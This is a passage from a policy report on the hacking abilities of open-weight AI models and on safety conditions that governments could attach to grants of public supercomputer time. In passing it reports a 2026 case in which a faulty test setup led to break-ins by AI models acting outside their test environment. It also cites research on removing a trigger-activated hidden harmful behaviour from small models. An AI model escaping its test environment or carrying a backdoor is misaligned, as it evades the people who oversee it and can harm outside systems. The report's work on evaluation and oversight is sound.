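Evaluators have also measured how many months open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking, as the table shows.

| Evaluator and test | Open-weight model | Closed model it matches | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, 70 tasks on single skills | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| UK AISI, 70 tasks on single skills | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
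| UK AISI, attack on a simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, several benchmarks combined | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, combined cyber index (October 2026) | GLM-5.3 | Not given | 6 to 7 months |

The last estimate comes from *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's collection of its findings on the subject. Epoch AI uses a different index from UK AISI, so the estimate does not prove that the gap is growing. In UK AISI's tests the gap had narrowed, from between six and ten months for most of 2025, but UK AISI warned that this might not last. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever seen, and its estimates did not show whether open models would follow. A longer lag in October would fit with those jumps, and it exceeds the four months that Epoch AI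 found for general ability.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows the gap in practice. The evaluators had each model attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 got to step 11, Kimi K3 to step 17 and the best American models to step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models completed it in six and seven. In tests on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, the most serious kind of success, while the best models did so on 20. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so Kimi K3's one success shows that it can break into small, badly protected networks but not necessarily into a well-run company's network.

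Open models are also cheap to use for attacks. On tasks that both models always solved, UK AISI paid $12.50 per task with Claude Opus 4.5 and calculated a cost of $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the same money, an attacker could make about 45 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for each one with Claude Opus 4.5.

Semafor's technology columnist wrote in *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* (July 2026) that Chinese open models did not yet seem capable of doing much damage, and that a ban would be futile. The claim about damage looks weaker after October, when Epoch AI reported a test on the Firefox browser. Firefox's developers publish the code of a security fix before users receive it in an update. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each. Each attack needed a single click from the victim. Z.ai had strengthened its safeguards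 in August, but either they did not prevent this or the researchers got round them.

The argument that a ban would be futile is stronger. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) interprets a June warning from the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, as an admission that nobody can reserve strong hacking ability for well-meaning users. On this view, the lag between closed and open models gives defenders a few months to repair their systems. If that lag stayed at six or seven months, open models would match the closed models of April 2026 towards the end of the year.

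The developers responsible for this spread are few and well funded. Moonshot was on course for a funding round at a $50 billion valuation in August. Arcee's models are much weaker, and most recipients of public computing time train models weaker than Arcee's, so a government does not shorten the time defenders have to prepare by giving a start-up 50,000 GPU-hours.

### Harms that need no frontier model

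Many crimes need much less than GLM-5.3. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026), of the American research organisation RAND, studied what someone could do with models of under 30 billion parameters, which can often run on a good home computer. Puri first looked at the test scores of more than 5,000 open language models and found that the size of model needed to reach a given score had fallen about tenfold in a year.

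Puri then estimated how much computing several kinds of campaign would need, including disinformation, phishing, cloned voices and faked images. Each estimate started from a real case, such as the automated disinformation around the Brexit referendum or an email scam that cost companies millions of dollars. Puri broke each case into tasks, such as writing a post or generating ten seconds of speech, and measured how much computing each took on an Nvidia V100, an old chip. Because the lengths of the posts and recordings were uncertain, Puri repeated the calculation many times with different values. Ten V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, were enough for every campaign, even at the upper end of the estimates.

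These figures show that the computing is affordable, but they don't show that the campaigns would work. Puri acknowledges that nobody has fully proved that models this small are good enough. In one experiment that Puri cites, people correctly identified faked faces only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In another, a model with 7 billion parameters was more persuasive on political topics than a human control group. Puri also cites large rises in reported fraud and phishing since 2022, but few reports include the name of the model involved, and fraud was growing for other reasons too.

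Compute thresholds cannot deal with these harmful campaigns. Puri found that ordinary work, such as predicting protein structures or transcribing calls, uses more computing than any of them. A limit low enough to stop a fraudster would therefore also stop a biomedical laboratory.

One more small developer hardly changes the risk from these campaigns, because Google, Alibaba and OpenAI already give away capable models that run on modest hardware. Specialised tools may be an exception. A start-up that released an unusually convincing voice-cloning model could give fraudsters something new, even though it would be tiny by the standards of AI law.

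The evidence that current models help with biological weapons is much less clear. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. This is better evidence than a written test, because much laboratory skill is practical and hard to learn from text. But the trial could have missed a modest benefit, and it does not show how much a trained biologist would gain. Open-weight models have also since overtaken the closed models of mid-2025 in general ability, and CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answers sensitive biology questions that American models refuse. If newer models do help, people will be able to get that help from open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw.

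### Risks that arise only at the frontier

Some dangers depend on a developer being the first to reach an ability. When a developer builds the first model that can find a new class of software flaw, nobody has defences ready. If another developer reaches the same ability seven months later, customers of the first developer's closed model have had time to repair their systems, though many will not have done so. Running large groups of agents that act together, as in the attack on Hugging Face, requires a strong model and enough chips to run hundreds of copies for days. Only a few companies have both, and the same companies would hold political and economic power on the scale that worries critics of concentration.

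These dangers depend on how many developers reach the frontier, and public support has not changed that number so far. EUROPA, which is to have open weights, is the only funded project that might change it. If EUROPA outperforms the state of the art, Europe will have an alternative to American and Chinese suppliers, but anyone will be able to download a frontier model that cannot be recalled. Given its computing budget, EUROPA is more likely to produce a good European model that trails the best open-weight models of mid-2027 and adds little to what attackers can already download.

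## Safety conditions attached to public computing time

Almost every developer that trains on public machines stays below the compute thresholds at which the heavier legal duties begin. Governments can still set safety rules for these firms through the contracts they accept in return for free computing time. A ministry or supercomputing centre can add conditions to those contracts without new legislation.

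### What the host can see

When a company trains on its own chips, a regulator has to rely mostly on the company's figures. The centre that runs a public supercomputer has its own records of which firm holds each account, how many chips a job is using and for how long, and it can stop the job.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) concludes that commercial providers could probably use billing records and basic technical data to recognise a large training run and measure its compute. A provider can't tell what kind of data the model is learning from, or whether anyone has run a particular safety test, unless the customer gives it access to its code and data. A government could require that access in return for a grant of computing time.

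The host's records are also more accurate than an outsider's estimate. An inspector who assumed normal utilisation could have put the compute behind Arcee's Trinity Large at three times the real figure, whereas a host can measure its chips' actual utilisation. The size of a grant also limits the compute it can supply. A million GPU-hours on H100-class chips would deliver at most 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, even if every chip ran at peak speed throughout, which is about a third of the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

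However, the host sees only what happens on its own machine. A firm can copy a half-trained model to a commercial cloud and finish training it there, and a company with its own supercomputer, such as Domyn, can finish training it on that. The government also loses most of its leverage once training ends and the firm has the weights. It can then sue for breach of contract or refuse the next grant, but a refusal deters only firms that expect to apply again.

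### Possible conditions, from application to release

The granting body would first check who owns the firm, who will use the accounts and what the model is for. It would pay for most of this work, and the firm would supply documents. The check should also cover any base model the firm plans to use. A firm that uses 30,000 GPU-hours to teach a strong open-weight model to find software flaws could produce something more dangerous than a firm that uses two million GPU-hours to train a model for Baltic languages.

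Before training, the firm would file a plan with the expected FLOP, the number of chips, the dates, the type of data and the base model. This would add little work because the firm needs most of this information for its application. During the run, the host would compare the plan with its own records and ask for an explanation if, for example, the run used a quarter more compute than estimated.

Evaluators would test the model for skills such as hacking at agreed checkpoints. The firm could give them one of the copies it saves during training. Training should continue during the tests, because a firm with 700 reserved chips that stopped for a week would waste about 118,000 GPU-hours, worth $176,000 to $353,000 at Epoch AI's rental prices. The test of the finished model matters most, because reinforcement learning after the earlier checkpoints can add dangerous skills. Since the tests mainly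 protect people who are not the firm's customers, the government should pay the evaluators and add the computing time they use to the grant.

The host and the firm would share the work of protecting the weights, each paying for its own part. The host would control who can log in and flag unusually large transfers out of the machine, and the firm would protect its passwords and any copies it takes away. Many projects would need little beyond this, because a grant could follow the EU's Code of Practice in exempting a model from security measures when a more capable one is free to download.

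The firm would wait for a fixed period, perhaps a week, before publishing the weights, while the evaluators compared the model with the strongest ones that anyone can already download. They would object only if the model added a dangerous ability that those models lack. The delay would hurt the firm, so the release should go ahead if the government does not answer in time. Otherwise an understaffed office could block a model just by falling behind.

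The firm would also report incidents such as the theft of its weights, or a model acting outside its test environment, to the host and the evaluators within days. This takes little work in a normal year. The reports would be most useful to other firms that use the same tools. In 2026, for example, a configuration error in one supplier's tests led to break-ins by models from several developers.

### What existing programmes require

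The main programmes' published terms contain parts of these conditions, usually for other purposes. In Europe, EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI and Data-Intensive Applications Access Mode* (2024) set out the rules for an earlier type of AI grant. The host checked that each project was technically feasible, and two independent experts scored it for excellence, for innovation and impact, and for the quality of its plan. Winners agreed not to use the results for military purposes and had to file a final report within three months. A missing report could disqualify the whole research group from future grants.

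EuroHPC JU's open call for scientific users, *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025), has a stated focus on "ethical" AI but lists essentially the same three criteria. Companies with the largest industrial grants must file a progress report as well as a final one, according to *EuroHPC JU Large Scale Access to AI Factories for Industrial AI Innovation*, a listing on the grant-search site Granted. EuroHPC could ask for evaluation results in the progress report without adding a procedure.

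Users of Britain's AI Research Resource sign agreements with the universities that host the machines. The University of Bristol's *Access Terms* cover Isambard-AI. Users must comply with the EU AI Act where relevant and with any British AI laws, and must answer reasonable requests for information about their data and results. The university can halt any program to protect the system or other users. It can also end a user's access if the use poses a security risk "to the System or any third party", which could plausibly cover a model that attacks outside computers. The terms do not require evaluations, a FLOP estimate, approval before release or reports of a model's misbehaviour.

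The terms also give little protection to a firm's weights. Users are responsible for securing their own accounts and material, and the university limits its total liability to £1,000 in most cases, so a firm whose weights leaked through the host's mistake could recover very little. The terms bar commercial use as well, but Sovereign AI offers start-ups time on the same machine, so those start-ups presumably sign different terms.

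The University of Bristol's *Schedule 1* reproduces the conditions under which UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research, paid for Isambard-AI. One clause requires the university and UKRI to identify ethical issues in "the Project" and get any approval it needs. But the definition of the project covers buying and running the machine and managing access to it, and expressly excludes users' research.

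UKRI's Innovator route, which offered 50,000 to 150,000 GPU-hours, treated the first month as a trial for applicants who had not used a smaller grant. UKRI released the full award only once these applicants had shown that their planned use was feasible and could be scaled up. A safety checkpoint could work in the same way. Under UKRI's *AI open access call*, which offered up to 1.4 million hours per project in 2026, the government can also pause a user's access when urgent national work needs the machine.

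In April 2026 the minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answered a parliamentary question about how the government stops users from infringing copyright on these computers, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). She said that the access agreements are binding and that a suspected breach can lead to an investigation, suspension or the loss of the allocation. The question also asked about monitoring and audits, but she described no routine checks. If there are none, the host investigates only when it already suspects a breach.

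Some current rules favour publication. Isambard-AI's users agree to share useful results with the public, and the EU's Frontier AI Grand Challenge requires broad community access to the finished models, according to the European Digital SME Alliance. A condition that allowed evaluators to delay a release would have to override these rules.

India subsidises computing time on commercial providers' chips, so the government would have to write safety conditions into its contracts with them. Larger requests get extra review, but it is unclear whether that review covers safety. Users dislike the seven-day cap on leases, but it would give providers a regular chance to check each project. California's CalCompute has no users yet, so its planners could include safety conditions from the start.

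Europe's planned gigafactories face a conflict between inspecting companies' models and keeping them confidential. EuroHPC JU calls for facilities of "secure and trustworthy AI" in its tender documents, but its detailed requirements for operators concern keeping data and control within the EU. EuroHPC JU also wants to assure companies that their models will stay under their exclusive control. Member states will decide how to use their own share of the capacity, and could attach conditions to it if they make clear in advance what an evaluator may see.

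Davies and Vipra have already recommended that governments explore conditions on access to public computers, as one way to prevent private companies from capturing the value of those computers. They also want environmental commitments from users and suppliers.

### Shared testing for firms without a safety team

A small firm could not meet these conditions alone, since it rarely employs anyone who can test for biological or hacking risks. Government evaluators are the most obvious substitute. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, according to Stan, and supervising the large laboratories will probably take most of their time. Britain's AI Security Institute could also test small firms' models, and the UK government has promised it dedicated computing time.

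The institute paid $12.50 per hacking task with Claude Opus 4.5, and at that rate 70 tasks attempted ten times each would cost less than $9,000. The main cost is the specialists who design the tests and interpret the results, and a common test suite would spread that cost over many firms. Evaluators should keep some tests secret so that developers can't train for them. With a common suite, one badly configured test could let many models onto the internet, so hosts should run the tests in a closed part of the machine that also blocks outgoing connections.

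Regulators can also give advice in a sandbox, though the Commission would have to extend EU sandboxes from products to models. Governments can buy missing tools. Sovereign AI has up to £100 million for contracts with British start-ups and small firms, and one of its first challenges is to find ways to manage the risks of AI agents. A similar contract could pay a start-up to build tests that other grant holders would use for free.

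Large laboratories could contribute too. *Position* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a law requiring any laboratory that releases a frontier model to publish a small "analog" within one to three months. The analog would have 0.5 to 5 per cent of the original's parameters and be trained on the same data and to imitate the original's answers. Researchers with a small grant of computing time could then develop safety methods on it and transfer them to the larger model.

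The evidence that safety methods transfer between models of different sizes comes from small models. In one experiment that Upadhyay and colleagues cite, researchers removed a hidden harmful behaviour from a model with 0.5 billion parameters by adjusting its internal values. When they carried the adjustment over to models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, the rate at which a trigger set off the behaviour fell from about 100 per cent to below 5. Another experiment tested transfer from 1 billion parameters to 8 billion. But under the proposal, a frontier model would be 20 to 200 times the size of its analog. If safety methods did transfer that far, attacks might as well, so the proposal requires a security evaluation before release.

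Upadhyay and colleagues at the AI company Martian estimate that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost about $93,000. They allow 5,700 GPU-hours for the main training stage, which would cover only about 100 billion tokens at 25 per cent utilisation. Training on 2 trillion tokens, as Tilde did, would take about 108,000 GPU-hours and cost $160,000 to $320,000 at Epoch AI's prices, which is still a trivial sum for a frontier laboratory.

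### An invented firm with a million GPU-hours

Suppose Larkfield, a fictional British company with 25 staff, wins 1 million GPU-hours, worth $1.5 million to $3 million, to build a coding model and plans to publish the weights. It uses 700,000 of the hours on its main run, running 700 chips for six weeks, and the rest on experiments and later training. At 25 per cent utilisation, the main run takes about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold for a general-purpose model but far below the one for systemic risk.

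The table gives rough assumptions about the work each condition would add if evaluators test saved copies of the model while training continues and government specialists do most of the testing.

| Condition | Larkfield's staff time | Government staff time | Delay to release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and purpose check | 1 week | 1 week | None |
| Training plan | 1 week | 1 week | None |
| Evaluations at three checkpoints | 4 weeks | 7 weeks | 2 weeks |
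| Security for weights | 4 weeks | 1 week | None |
| Decision before release | 1 week | 1 week | 1 week |
| Setting up incident reports | 1 week | 1 week | None |
| **Total** | **12 weeks** | **12 weeks** | **3 weeks** |

At $250,000 a year per specialist, or about $5,000 a week, the work would cost Larkfield and the government $60,000 each. Another 10,000 GPU-hours for the tests would add $15,000 to $30,000. Larkfield's share would be 2 to 4 per cent of the value of its grant. Even if the work took three times as long, Larkfield's share would be no more than 12 per cent.

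Without shared testing, hiring five specialists for a year would cost Larkfield $1.25 million, or between 42 and 83 per cent of the value of the grant. A government that imposed the conditions without paying for evaluators would probably drive away the small firms the grant was meant to help.

The evaluators might also find that Larkfield's model is better at breaking into computers than any model people can already download. The firm would then need to do more safety training and another round of tests, and might have to offer the model only through its own servers. Customers would still get the product that way, but the firm would lose the publicity and outside contributions that open weights can bring.

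UKRI's funding rules suggest one way to reduce the added cost of safety work. In the 2026 call, a small company doing experimental development could receive computing time worth up to 45 per cent of its eligible project costs and had to fund the rest itself. A company receiving $1.5 million of computing time would therefore have to spend at least $1.8 million of its own money. If UKRI counted safety work as an eligible cost, Larkfield's $60,000 could be part of that $1.8 million.

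The government could staff these checks only for large grants. UKRI's 2026 call offered about 8 million GPU-hours, enough for eight projects of Larkfield's size, which would need about two full-time evaluators in total. The same checks on all 237 projects that India had approved by August 2026 would take about 57 people, more than the EU's entire evaluation unit. Most small grants should therefore need only the identity check and a declaration of the base model, plus further tests if that model already has a strong dangerous capability.

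### Delay and the pull of private clouds

A three-week delay could matter to a company close to the frontier, since GLM-5.2 probably led the open-weight models for only a month. But public grants of Larkfield's size do not produce models that compete at that level, and a firm that sells legal or engineering software loses less by waiting. Delay at the start would do more damage, because many applicants come to public programmes for quick access. EuroHPC should therefore keep deciding on its smallest grants within two days.

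Some firms would rather pay for a commercial cloud than accept the conditions. But Larkfield would have to spend at least $1.5 million to avoid a $60,000 burden, so most small firms would probably accept them. Demand for public computing time also exceeds supply. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (June 2026) reported more than 200 applications for over 67 million GPU-hours in three months. According to Granted, EuroHPC has at times closed MareNostrum 5 and LUMI to new allocations because of high demand. Firms with plenty of money and firms with something to hide are the most likely to leave, and an evaluator would most want to examine those with something to hide.

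Firms would have less reason to leave public computing for commercial providers if those providers made similar checks. Heim and colleagues propose that cloud companies help secure models, keep records of computing use, verify customers' identities and some of their activities, and cut off customers who break the rules. Banks already do similar work to combat money laundering, and airlines verify passengers and can refuse to let them board. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI directed providers to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models, but President Trump revoked it in 2025.

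Heim and colleagues limit their proposal to the largest customers, whose workloads cost tens of millions of dollars or more, partly to protect other customers' privacy. A firm that moved a $3 million run from a public machine to a private cloud would escape both sets of checks. A lower limit would catch it but require cloud companies to monitor thousands of ordinary businesses. Heim and colleagues also warn that developers could move to countries with weaker oversight unless governments act together. Conditions on public computing time can work without such an agreement because a firm that leaves loses the free time, but they reach only firms that want the grant.

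### The state as sponsor and judge

A government that pays for a model has a reason to want it to succeed. Some of the British start-ups that receive computing time give the government a right of first refusal on later investments, so the state could become a shareholder in a company whose model it has to test. In the EU, the Commission enforces the AI Act, helps fund the computers and is preparing a fund that could buy stakes in AI companies. Officials could feel pressure to pass a model they had promoted. They could also misuse the power to delay a release, for example to protect a favoured national company from a competitor.

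Commercial evaluators also have conflicts of interest if the developers they test are their customers. For public grants, it would be better to use a government evaluator with its own budget and management, separate from the office that chooses the winners. The evaluator should publish its criteria before firms apply and its main findings after the models are released, and firms should be able to appeal to someone outside both offices. UKRI's 2026 call relied on applicants to review one another's proposals, which would be a poor way to make safety decisions because a reviewer could gain from delaying a competitor.

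Firms may also fear that officials will leak their models or pass them to a competitor. Evaluators could reduce this risk by running their tests on the host's machine, so they never need to take a copy of the weights.
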